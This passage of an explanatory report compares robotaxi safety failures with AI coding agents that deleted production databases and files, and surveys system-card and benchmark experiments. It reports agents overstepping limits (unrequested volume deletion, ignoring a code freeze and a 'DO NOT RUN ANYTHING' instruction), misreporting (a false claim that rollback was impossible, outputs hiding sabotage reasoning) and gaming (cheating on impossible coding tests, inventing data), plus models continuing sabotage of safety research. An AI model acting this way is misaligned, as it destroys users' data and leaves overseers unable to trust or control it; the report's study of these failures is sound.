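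A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not necessarily trigger such a report. The document that opened the school-bus investigation lists no crashes and one media report, and NHTSA's later request has separate instructions for incidents that were not reportable under the order. Bauranov notes that the order also excludes near-misses, system shutdowns and sensor failures, and wants NHTSA to extend it to cover more of them.

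The order gives a manufacturer little new information about its own cars. Waymo discovered the first known case of the recalled behaviour through its own monitoring. The reports are more useful for learning from other companies' crashes, though the published accounts are short. A competitor checking whether its cars might make Waymo's school-bus mistake would have found nothing about it in the reports until someone was hit. NASA has run a confidential system for reporting near-misses in aviation since 1976, and Bauranov points out that robotaxi companies have no equivalent.

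### The arithmetic of patching

Whether repair after each incident can make a system safe depends on how many kinds of situations the system does not handle and how common each kind is. A simple model describes this relationship exactly.

Suppose that situation type i occurs on any given trip with probability p<sub>i</sub>, that it causes a failure whenever it occurs, and that the company repairs it after seeing it once. The probability that type i has still not occurred after n trips is (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup>. For small p<sub>i</sub>, this is very close to exp(−p<sub>i</sub>·n). A type that has occurred causes no more failures, while one that has not still contributes p<sub>i</sub> to the failure rate. The expected residual rate is the sum over all types:

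R(n) = Σ p<sub>i</sub>·exp(−p<sub>i</sub>·n)

Two hypothetical fleets each start with one failure per 1,000 trips. The first fleet's failures come from 100 situation types, each occurring once in 100,000 trips. The second's come from 100,000 types, each occurring once in 100 million trips.

| Trips driven | Short list: types repaired | Short list: failures per million trips | Long tail: types repaired | Long tail: failures per million trips |
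|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 63 | 368 | 100 | 999 |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.045 | 995 | 990 |
| 10 million | 100 | almost 0 | 9,516 | 905 |
| 100 million | 100 | almost 0 | 63,212 | 368 |

After a million trips, each failure type on the short list would have occurred ten times on average without repairs. The remaining failure rate is 0.001 × exp(−10), or about 4.5 failures in 100 million trips. In the long-tail fleet the exponent is only −0.01, so the failure rate has fallen by about 1%, even though engineers have repaired about 1,000 incidents, ten times as many as in the short-list fleet.

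A real fleet probably has failures from both kinds of list. If each kind accounted for half of the initial failures, the first million trips would cut the rate from 1,000 to about 495 per million, and the next million would cut it only to about 490. A company that extrapolated from its early progress would expect far more improvement than it got.

### Telling a short list from a long tail

A company does not know its p<sub>i</sub> values, but it can estimate the residual rate from its records. The Good–Turing estimate of this rate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by n.

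The estimate works because the probability of seeing type i exactly once in n trips is about n·p<sub>i</sub>·exp(−p<sub>i</sub>·n). Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of types seen exactly once, which is about n·R(n), so dividing the observed number by n estimates R(n).

After a million trips, the short-list fleet would probably have seen almost every type several times and almost none just once. The long-tail fleet would have seen about 990 types once and only about five twice. Its estimate would be 990 divided by a million, which matches the 990 failures per million in the table.

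The company has to keep counting a situation after repairing it, even when the repaired system handles it well. If it logs only failures and its repairs work, each type of situation will appear exactly once. The short-list fleet would then count 100 one-time types and estimate 100 failures per million trips, about 2,000 times the true figure.

The answer also depends on what counts as one type. If "passing a stopped school bus" is a single type, Waymo saw it many times and should have eliminated it with the first repair. If the violations are instead sorted by cause, they include at least two types, a wrong priority between two rules and a wrong answer from a remote assistant, and perhaps others that nobody has published. A type here should be no broader than the set of situations that one repair will fix, but engineers may not know what that set is until they have tried the repair.

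### Where the model is too optimistic

The formula assumes perfect repairs. If a repair works only half the time and the company tries again after each recurrence, progress takes twice as many trips. After a million trips, the short-list fleet would then have 6.7 failures per million trips instead of 0.045. Missed incidents also slow progress, which is a problem with a reporting system that covers only collisions. If the company notices only one occurrence in ten, a million trips reduce the failure rate only as much as 100,000 would with full detection, to 368 per million.

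The model also assumes that updates introduce no new faults, but Waymo traced the recalled behaviour to an update. Adding one new type of fault that occurs once in 100,000 trips would raise the short-list fleet's final rate more than 200-fold.

It also assumes that the world doesn't change. A company that expands to new cities encounters new road layouts and local customs, which change the list of types as well as the number of trips. Trips also aren't always independent. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco stalled hundreds of Waymo's cars. Koopman explains in Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that human drivers react to such an event in different ways, while cars running the same software can all fail in the same way at once.

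The model is too pessimistic because it treats every type as unrelated, so a repair fixes only the type that prompted it. But better braking or pedestrian detection helps in many situations that nobody has listed. A fleet with good general skills could therefore improve faster than the long-tail column shows.

### Koopman's long tail and Waymo's crash record

Koopman believes that driving resembles the second fleet. He compares the problem to learning about a lottery from a million purchased tickets, which would probably not include a single grand prize. Severe crashes are also rare per mile, but there are so many kinds of rare situations that together they matter. Many are new combinations of ordinary things, such as a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the street, so a school bus can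 be one.

He does not demand that companies catch every case. They need to catch enough for people to accept the remaining risk, which he thinks is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. In the meantime, robotaxis rely on remote assistants for situations that their software cannot resolve. Koopman approves of this arrangement if four conditions hold:

- The car recognises when it needs help.
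- The assistant understands the scene, including what led up to it.
- The assistant has enough time and control to resolve the problem.
- The company limits the assistant's mistakes through training, qualification and monitoring, because the car usually cannot catch them.

The Cruise car failed the third condition by moving before anyone could answer. In Austin on 12 January, the Waymo car stopped, requested help and waited, but the assistant misjudged the scene and nothing caught the mistake. A pause gives a person the chance to prevent harm, but how much it helps depends on that person's judgment. Cars also share assistants, so Koopman wants companies to plan for emergencies in which many cars request help at once.

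Waymo's crash record is the strongest evidence on the other side. At the time of the recall, the company claimed 80% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. These figures already include the harm caused by the rare situations the cars had met up to that point. If they are right, a company can make automated driving in a bounded domain considerably safer than human driving without first finding every gap in the specification.

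These figures come from Waymo and measure crashes. None of the violations behind the recall ended in a collision, so a car could regularly pass stopped school buses without affecting these percentages. Koopman responds to such cases that "getting lucky doesn't scale." The record on deaths is still too short to support a conclusion. At the 2025 American average, which Bauranov gives as 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would also have had about two deaths over Waymo's 200 million miles.

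There is no good comparison between Waymo and human drivers around stopped school buses. Austin's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, so Waymo's 25 tickets are well under 1% of the total. However, the public records do not give Waymo's share of the traffic that meets school buses. If that share is smaller than its share of illegal passes, its cars did worse than the average driver.

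Koopman's argument and Waymo's record are compatible if most unfamiliar situations end harmlessly because the car can still see people and brake. Besides patching the software, a company can narrow the operating domain to exclude places and conditions its cars handle badly. In 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars could drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a repair. NHTSA also reports that in another recall, over cars that entered closed construction zones on freeways, the company restricted freeway driving until it had a remedy.

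In the formula, a restriction like this sets p<sub>i</sub> to zero for every type that occurs only under the excluded conditions, including types that nobody has seen yet. Patching removes one type at a time, and only after it has occurred. But a restriction also reduces service. The one Austin's school district requested would have taken Waymo's cars off the road for about eight hours of each school day. Waymo kept driving during those hours, relying on its software update, and its cars passed at least five more stopped buses by mid-January.

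## Coding agents that deleted databases and files, 2025 and 2026

Coding agents write, test and run software for their users, often with access to live data. Since mid-2025, several have deleted data that people needed. The public accounts are less detailed than the reports on the Cruise crash, because most come from the person who lost the data or from a company with a product to defend. The most complete record concerns PocketOS, a small company whose founder and hosting provider each published an account.

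### One request at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mainly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's live production database, which its customers depend on. The founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the following day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a password or key was not the one a service expected. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files, at the hosting company Railway.

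The deletion required an access token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane writes that PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know it could also delete storage. The agent then sent a single `volumeDelete` request with the token and the volume's ID to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control the service. Railway did not require confirmation. Nine seconds later, the database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume were gone.

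Secondary accounts differ on which credential the agent found. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) says it was an AWS key, which would give access to Amazon's cloud service. But both parties to the incident describe a Railway token, and the command that Crane published goes to Railway's address.

Crane and Railway disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane says Railway's customers could not limit a token to particular operations or environments, so every token was "effectively root". Mahmoud Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that this token had account-wide access, the broadest of several types, and that Railway also offered tokens for a single project or environment. He concedes that the setup process did not make clear which type to pick. A token for staging alone might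 have blocked the request, but not if staging and production shared the volume.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. The reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weaker evidence than that word suggests, because a language model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the conversation and the question it was asked. The reply fits the known facts, but the deletion request is a much better record of what happened.

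In its reply, the agent also quoted a rule from its instructions that prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The rule did not literally cover the deletion, which makes this a specification gap. The agent applied the rule to storage volumes only after deleting one. It also quoted an instruction never to guess, which does cover the case but is too vague for the harness to check.

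### The recovery and the repair

Crane first restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway had a newer copy. Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion had also made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored the data within an hour on Sunday evening. It adds that a three-month gap remained, but this probably describes the situation before Sunday. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim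 of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says the recovery appears complete and quotes Crane's message of relief.

Railway's main fix was to make its API wait 48 hours before deleting a volume. The dashboard already had this delay, which gave customers time to change their minds, but the API had deleted volumes immediately. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to reconsider how customers choose tokens. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

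Railway's staff already knew about the missing delay. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer asked for help with a volume that had disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. An employee replied that `volumeDelete` was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. That customer had therefore already lost data through the same gap, but Railway closed it only in the week of Crane's widely read post.

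The delay is a better repair than a patch for one situation because it applies to every volume deletion through the API, whatever led to the request, including mistakes nobody has made yet. In this respect it resembles Waymo's restrictions on freeway driving more than Waymo's school-bus update. But it covers only one kind of deletion. In a later support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway's engineers for a similar rescue after a command inside the database had removed its tables. The delay did not apply because the volume still existed. A reply said Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups.

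### Four more losses

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a service for building software through conversation with an AI, deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database. Vanlightly, who writes a blog about software systems, recounts that Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to touch anything. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever, but he tried a rollback and it worked.

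A few days later, Vanlightly came across a second case. Anurag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, when it deleted his files. The agent reportedly mistook a failed command for a successful one and carried on. To see how this can destroy data, suppose an agent tries to create a folder called "archive", the command fails, and the agent then moves 50 files into "archive" one at a time. Because the folder doesn't exist, a common version of the move command renames the first file to "archive". Each later file then replaces the one before it, leaving only the fiftieth.

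The third case, in July 2026, involved Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) describes how a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure on its own.

Versions of Prisma before the current one plan a change to a database's structure by replaying all earlier changes in a scratch copy, called a "shadow database". Will Madden of Prisma (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the tool wipes this copy at the start of every run, without asking. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which sounds like a harmless comparison, and gave the live database's address as the address of the shadow database. Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding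 it from an outdated history.

The reset affected all 22 tables. It deleted users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, and it removed two tables completely because the old history did not include them. A few minutes later the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was at fault. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

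The fourth loss was of files. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's claim, made in a since-deleted Reddit post, that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The agent then apologised, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *'I broke something'*.

### Where the resemblance to Cruise holds

These incidents most clearly resemble the Cruise crash in that the system acted on a mistaken view of the situation. By its own account, the PocketOS agent treated a volume as if it belonged only to staging. The Opus 5 agent supplied a live database where Prisma expected a disposable one, and Gemini CLI continued as though a failed command had worked. In each case a simple check could have corrected the mistake, such as looking up which services used the volume or listing the contents of the folder. The Replit case is different because, by Lemkin's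 account, he had told the agent about the freeze and it broke a clear instruction.

Cruise's automatic pullover is harder to compare with the agent's deletion of the volume, because Cruise's engineers had designed the pullover, while no engineer had designed a routine for deleting a volume after a credential mismatch. A reviewer could have found the pullover in Cruise's requirements and asked when it would be dangerous. The agent put together the deletion from a token it found and a documented command, so a review of Cursor's or Railway's design would not have shown it as a planned step.

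The Opus 5 wipe comes closer, because Prisma always empties its scratch database. Other tools' error messages lead an agent towards harm. Madden's example is a warning that stops a command and then names the option that would bypass it, `--force`. An agent trying to get the command to succeed will often add the option. In one such case that Madden describes, a request about a single field led to the loss of 87 tables, in a project whose settings pointed to the production database.

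The order of events also differs. At Cruise, a collision came first and the car's response added to the injury. The Gemini CLI case followed the same order, in that something went wrong and the agent's next steps did the damage. *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a similar case. A database connection failed while the user was running Antigravity, Google's coding tool, with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The user stopped the command and found the whole database empty. The agent said it had been trying to reset an administrator's password.

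The PocketOS case fits only partly. The initial setback, a credential mismatch in staging, harmed nobody, and all of the damage came from the attempt to fix it. In the Opus 5 case, the first harmful act was itself the error, and the agent then responded about as well as an agent can after an error, by stopping, checking and telling the developer.

The incidents therefore only weakly support a claim in Abdelwahab's reply. He writes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent "tends to keep going, sometimes making things worse". That describes the Gemini CLI case but not the Opus 5 case, and it hardly applies to his own company's incident, where one request did all the damage. Railway also sells services designed for agents, so it has an interest in presenting the agent as the unreliable part.

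All the agents acted without waiting for help. The Cruise car sent a request to its remote staff but did not wait for the answer, while the PocketOS agent deleted the volume without asking Crane anything. In the Opus 5 case, the developer had already let the agent run commands without stopping for approval.

The agents' reports after these incidents were mostly unlike Cruise's. The Opus 5 agent disclosed its mistake within minutes, without being asked. The PocketOS agent gave a detailed answer when asked. In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, a Claude agent that had destroyed a year of lecture notes blamed its own carelessness.

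Replit's agent is the exception, and its false report was potentially more harmful than Cruise's incomplete one, which did not add to the pedestrian's injuries. If Lemkin had accepted that a rollback was impossible, a temporary loss would have become permanent. An agent can mislead someone in this way without intending to deceive, by stating a guess about recovery as a fact. Ordinary software can do the same, as Railway's interface did at PocketOS when it made the surviving backups look unavailable.

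### What a safe stop means in software

Stopping a coding agent usually does little harm, which is a good reason to have agents stop more readily than cars do. A car that stops in a live lane can cause another crash, but if the harness blocks an agent's next command, the files stay as they are and the user loses a little time.

The harness or the agent's credentials must enforce a stop, because a typed instruction is only more text for the model to read. Crane cites a Cursor incident from December 2025 in which a user wrote "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then immediately ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly attributed the incident to a critical bug in how the product enforced its restrictions.

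A user must also be able to stop an agent in time. Claude Code deleted an average of 468 files a second in the September incident, so a user who needed ten seconds to notice and react would have lost nearly 4,700 files. At PocketOS, the agent sent one request and Railway's servers carried out the deletion, so closing Cursor a second later would have changed nothing. For actions like this, the agent has to pause before it sends the command.

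Crane therefore wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as an approval by text message or email. He also suggests a prompt to type the volume's name, but this would be weaker because an agent that can send the deletion request can usually send the confirmation too.

Sometimes stopping is the more dangerous choice. A migration is a series of commands that changes the structure of a database, and most applications work only with the structure they were written for. Suppose a migration moves customers' phone numbers to a new table in three steps:

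1. Create the new table.
2. Copy the numbers into it.
3. Delete the old column.

If an agent halts after the first or second step, the old numbers remain in place and the existing application keeps working. If it halts after the third step but before installing the new version of the application, the existing version looks for a column that no longer exists, and customers see errors until somebody finishes the update. Completing the update may then be safer than stopping, provided that the copy in the second step worked. If the copy failed, the third step has destroyed the only version of the numbers, and finishing the update quickly would hide the loss.

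Database transactions are a partial solution. A transaction is a group of commands that either all take effect or all fail, so if the agent stops halfway, the database can cancel the whole group. But some databases make structural changes permanent immediately, and no database transaction can restore a deleted file or undo a request to another company's service. An open transaction can also lock the records it has used, so an agent that stops without closing it may block everyone else who needs those records, much as immobilised robotaxis blocked fire crews.

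Madden describes how Prisma 8, the new version of the tool, makes interrupted migrations easier to handle. Each step of a migration checks beforehand that the database is in the expected state and afterward that the step worked. If the second check fails, Prisma cancels the migration and leaves the database as it was. On a repeat run, it skips any step whose result is already in place. The database also carries a marker of its structure's version, and a migration planned for another version will not start. Someone who finds an interrupted migration can then see how far it got and continue from there.

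These features suggest a software counterpart to the minimal risk condition, in which nothing further is changing, other users can work, and a person has enough information to finish the job or reverse it. An agent may have to complete one or two more steps to get there. Engineers can mark such stopping points for a planned migration, but an agent that improvises its commands would have to identify them as it goes, relying on an understanding of the situation that may already be wrong.

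### Undo and the backups an agent can reach

When a pause fails, recovery depends on a copy of the data that the agent could not delete. A backup provides this only if the credential that can delete the original cannot also delete the copy. Railway's disaster backups at another site met this condition, but PocketOS's volume backups did not. Madden mentions another case in which an agent deleted an Amazon database together with its snapshots.

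A backup's age matters too. PocketOS's three-month-old copy got the company running again but lacked every recent booking. Railway documents a more precise method, point-in-time recovery, in which the database continuously sends a log of its changes to separate storage. An administrator can then restore the database to a chosen moment, such as the second before a bad command. This would also help when tables are deleted inside a volume that still exists, a case the 48-hour delay did not cover.

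Restoring a backup can destroy data. When a Railway customer restores a volume backup, the service keeps the previous volume and waits for the customer to review the change, but restoring also deletes any backups newer than the chosen one. An agent that hurried to repair its mistake and picked an old backup could delete better ones, so an agent should pause before restoring a backup as much as before deleting data.

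Even a complete recovery doesn't undo all the harm. PocketOS recovered its data after about two days, but the rental firms had already spent a Saturday serving customers without records. Abdelwahab's advice is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The first half is easier to apply when deletion is rare. If an agent clears temporary files all day, delaying each deletion by 48 hours would bring little benefit, and the user would pay to store the files in the meantime.

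### How often agents do this

Reported incidents show that coding agents from more than one company can delete important data in ordinary use. They are very weak evidence of how often this happens.

Public reports can't establish how often coding agents wrongly delete data, because nobody outside the companies knows how many comparable tasks agents perform or what share of losses becomes public. Dramatic cases and popular products attract more coverage, and a business that loses data has reasons to keep quiet. With invented figures of ten publicly known deletions among ten million agent tasks, the rate would be one in a million if every deletion became public. If only one in a hundred did, there would be 1,000 deletions and the rate would be one in 10,000.

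Entries in the AI Incident Database, a public research collection, can be based on little evidence. *Incident 1469*, on PocketOS, is based on three press reports, with a link to Crane's post in an editor's note. Software assigned the incident's risk category and also suggests similar incidents by comparing their wording. For PocketOS, it suggests an incident in which a security robot fell into a fountain. *Incident 1676*, on the Opus 5 case, is based on one Reddit post and two blog articles. One of the blogs dates the incident to early August, although Antipov had reported it on 30 July.

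In this database, the editors group a new incident with an earlier one as a "variant" if it has the same causes, harms and AI system. This is sensible for a catalogue of the ways AI systems fail, but a failure that happened 500 times could appear as one record, so the number of records is not a count of events either.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from the news. According to the AI-generated summary in its *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent deleted all the backups and caused significant data loss, but Railway's recovery shows that some backups survived. An automatic summary of the first day's news can easily preserve what people believed that day.

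Vendors' collections of incidents need more caution. Madden lists several deletions and writes that most data loss caused by agents comes from a handful of commands for changing a database's structure. He gives no count, and his company makes a tool that removes those commands. Of the five main cases above, only the Opus 5 wipe clearly fits his description. The PocketOS agent deleted a storage volume, and Gemini CLI and Claude Code deleted ordinary files.

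Surveys could reach people whose losses never made the news. After hearing repeated reports of deleted production data, outages and actions taken against explicit instructions, the programmer Herb Sutter asked his readers in *Poll* whether they had seen agents do harm. But people who have seen harm are more likely to answer, and their answers do not show how many tasks went well.

The same problem rules out a Good–Turing estimate of the residual rate and most claims about trends. The false report in this set dates from 2025 and the quick admission from 2026. Better models might explain the difference, but two cases are too few to show that. Agent developers could publish the number of tasks their products run alongside the number of losses users report. Until they do, the better figures will come from experiments, where researchers decide how many tasks to run and record every outcome.

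## Experiments on what agents do after something goes wrong

AI developers run some of these experiments themselves before releasing a model and publish the results in a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) covers the subject in detail. Anthropic's main new concern was that the model sometimes took reckless actions to finish a user's task, so the company built two tests for that behaviour.

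### Destructive actions in coding tests

In one test, a user asks the model to finish a half-done job on a simulated production system. The job is hard to do without side effects, time is short, and nobody is available to answer questions. A run counts as destructive if the model goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by disrupting other users or services. It counts as ineffective if the model gives up before looking properly for a safe solution. This second category prevents an agent from getting a perfect score by refusing every job.

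Mythos Preview acted destructively in 0.3% of runs and ineffectively in another 0.5%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, part of an unofficial summary of the card, adds these together and compares the total of 0.8% with 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5. These totals include runs in which a model gave up too early but did no damage, so they overstate how often the older models were destructive. Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs in its description of the test. If there were 1,000, three were destructive, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.06% and 0.9%.

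For the other test, Anthropic collected real internal Claude Code sessions in which a model had done something destructive without explicit permission, such as deleting files or killing running jobs. It cut each session just before the destructive act, gave the preceding part to the model being tested, and let that model choose one next action. Another language model judged whether the action was destructive.

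The unofficial summary gives rates of 18–25% for Mythos Preview and 40–48% for Opus 4.6 "under prefill conditions". Prefilling usually means writing the first words of a model's reply and letting the model continue, which can strongly influence what it does. In this test, however, the prefill was the whole earlier session, with its commands and their results, and nobody wrote the beginning of a destructive action for the model.

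The card confirms that Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 and that all the rates were below 50%. It gives the exact percentages only in a chart, which separates clearly destructive actions from borderline ones, and it is unclear from the summary whether its ranges include both. Anthropic used sessions from both models because a model may behave differently when it takes over another model's work. The gap between the models depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used. Based on the summary's figures, Mythos Preview's rate could be anywhere from 38% to 63% of Opus 4.6's.

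Anthropic chose these sessions because they had gone wrong, so the 18–25% rate does not apply to Mythos Preview's coding sessions in general. If one session in 1,000 went wrong like this, a 25% rate among those that did would mean one destructive act in 4,000 sessions. This selection probably explains much of the difference from the 0.3% in the simulated test.

Even Opus 4.6, resuming sessions in which it had acted destructively, did something else more than half the time. One harmless rerun after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked. If an agent acts destructively in 25% of reruns and the repair changes nothing, five harmless reruns in a row would still happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

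### Later Claude models

Anthropic's later cards describe uneven progress. Anthropic reported substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions for Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.7. In June 2026, it rated Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview on its alignment tests and wrote that Mythos 5 still sometimes took destructive actions to further a user's goals.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the model that emptied a website's database in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. In September, with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes their successors as one underlying model with different safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic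 that the risk from misalignment remains low. These ratings cover far more than deleted files, so they can't extend the series of 25.0%, 8.2% and 0.8% from the simulated production test.

### When earlier mistakes stay in the record

Before each step, an agent's model reads a record that includes the agent's earlier mistakes. Developers train language models to continue text in a way that fits what came before, so a record full of errors might lead to more errors.

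A researcher could measure this directly by giving a model the same task with two records of equal length, one with errors and one without, and comparing what it does next. Equal length matters because a long record may itself make a model less accurate.

An invented example shows why the answer would matter. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of a task's 100 steps, so it makes one mistake per task on average. If its first mistake raises the chance to 5% for every later step, the average rises to about 2.5. The chance of completing a task without a mistake is 37% in both cases, so all the extra mistakes happen in tasks that have already gone wrong, and an agent would avoid them by stopping after its first mistake.

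In a related experiment reported in the Mythos Preview card, outside testers used the model as an AI research agent and gave it records in which small actions had already compromised AI safety research. An early version of the model actively continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When the testers gave Mythos Preview research tasks without such a record, they found no sabotage.

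This suggests that the record influenced the model, although the two sets of tasks may have differed in other ways. Sabotage is also a poor substitute for an honest mistake, such as misreading a folder name. The testers caution that a real agent would face this situation only if it had started the sabotage itself. Anthropic considers the weakness fairly narrow.

In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its output did not match its reasoning, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. A person who read only the output in those cases could have missed what the agent was doing.

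### Refusals that did not end the task

In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) studied how agents behave over several turns. They gave seven models tools to read and write files and run Python code, with a limit of ten turns. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and were already old by 2026.

One of the four tasks was to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Two were dilemmas, such as whether to change a patient's place on a waiting list to save a child. The fourth was a harmless request to calculate an average profit from a file.

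When asked to delete the record, four of the seven models refused in words but then used their tools anyway, which Yu and colleagues call "safety drift". They score strictly, counting any tool call after such a request as a failure, even one that only reads a file. But in the case they describe in detail, the agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the patient database several times, and then tried to run code to remove the record.

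The paper uses "operational hallucination" for repeated actions that ignore the state of the task. It counts a run when the agent makes the same tool call at least three times in a row. This happened in five of the 14 dilemma runs, three of the seven deletion runs and only one run of the harmless task. In that run, Llama-3.1 calculated the correct average and then kept recalculating it until it ran out of turns. Nothing had gone wrong, but the agent failed to detect that the task was complete.

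Yu and colleagues attribute these failures to the design of the agent loop. Their harness did not end the task when a model refused, so the model could keep choosing actions. This is plausible, but they did not test it by running the same models in a harness that stopped after a refusal. Each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, so the results show that these failures can happen but give little idea of how often.

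One proposed safeguard is a separate layer of software that compares each tool call with what the agent has said, tracks the state of the task and can force a stop. In a replay of the recorded safety-drift runs, a simulated version flagged every unsafe call before the agent had changed anything. But a handful of recorded runs is an easy test, and a replay can't show whether a live agent would respond to a blocked call by trying something else.

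### Broken tools and impossible tasks

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,874 simulated tasks in which a tool keeps failing. The situation is much like the one at PocketOS, where an agent looked for another way after a credential did not work. Each task offers a safe tool and a harmful tool that can achieve the same result. The prompt warns the agent not to use the harmful tool and explains what damage it would do. Whenever the agent calls the safe tool correctly, it gets an error message that attributes the failure to the system behind the tool.

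The tasks also put the agent under one of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, a financial loss or a shortage of resources. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool most often, with a score of 79.0%, while OpenAI's o3 chose it least often among the four models that Sehwag and colleagues highlight. All four chose the harmful tool much more often under pressure than without it.

The score for OpenAI's o4-mini also rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name, although the tool's function and the warnings stayed the same. The model seems to have relied partly on alarming words in the name. Names in real software can be misleading too, as with the Prisma command that sounded like a comparison but emptied a database.

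The score records only whether an agent chose the harmful tool. An agent that stopped and asked for help would therefore get the same score as one that kept retrying the broken tool until the test ended, even though asking for help is much better for the operator.

Impossible tasks test whether an agent will admit failure. Faced with a coding problem that has no honest solution, an agent can say so, or it can cheat, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Reward Hacking*, another page of the unofficial Mythos Preview summary, gives the following cheating rates for coding problems and for tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen:

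| Model | Coding, no instruction | Coding, told not to cheat | Screen tasks, neutral instruction | Screen tasks, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The instruction seems to have helped Mythos Preview on both kinds of task. With Opus 4.6, cheating fell slightly on coding problems but rose on screen tasks, which may be chance. The samples could be small, since all four coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts each. If so, Mythos Preview cheated on 15 coding attempts without the instruction and 8 with it, and chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in ten.

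The same page lists other responses to difficulty that Anthropic observed, including inventing input data, reinterpreting the problem without telling the user, and retrying a failed action hundreds of times. Retrying wastes time but is easy to notice. Inventing data is worse, because the user receives what looks like a finished job.

### Why agents carry on

These experiments suggest several reasons why an agent might continue when it should stop. Earlier errors in its record may influence its next step, its training may have rewarded finishing the task more than admitting failure, or its instructions may not cover what to do when the task fails. An operator could clear the errors from the record or add the missing instruction, but only the model's developer can change its training.

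A missing instruction is the easiest of these to test. The impossible tasks come closest to testing it, because they compare the same model with and without an instruction. Mythos Preview still cheated on 20% of the coding problems when given the instruction, which suggests that the missing instruction wasn't the whole problem. PropensityBench supports this, since its agents used the harmful tool despite an explicit warning. However, a ban on one action is different from a fallback. A fallback such as "If it fails twice, stop and tell the user" specifies what the agent should do when the permitted tool stays broken, which "Do not use this tool" leaves open.

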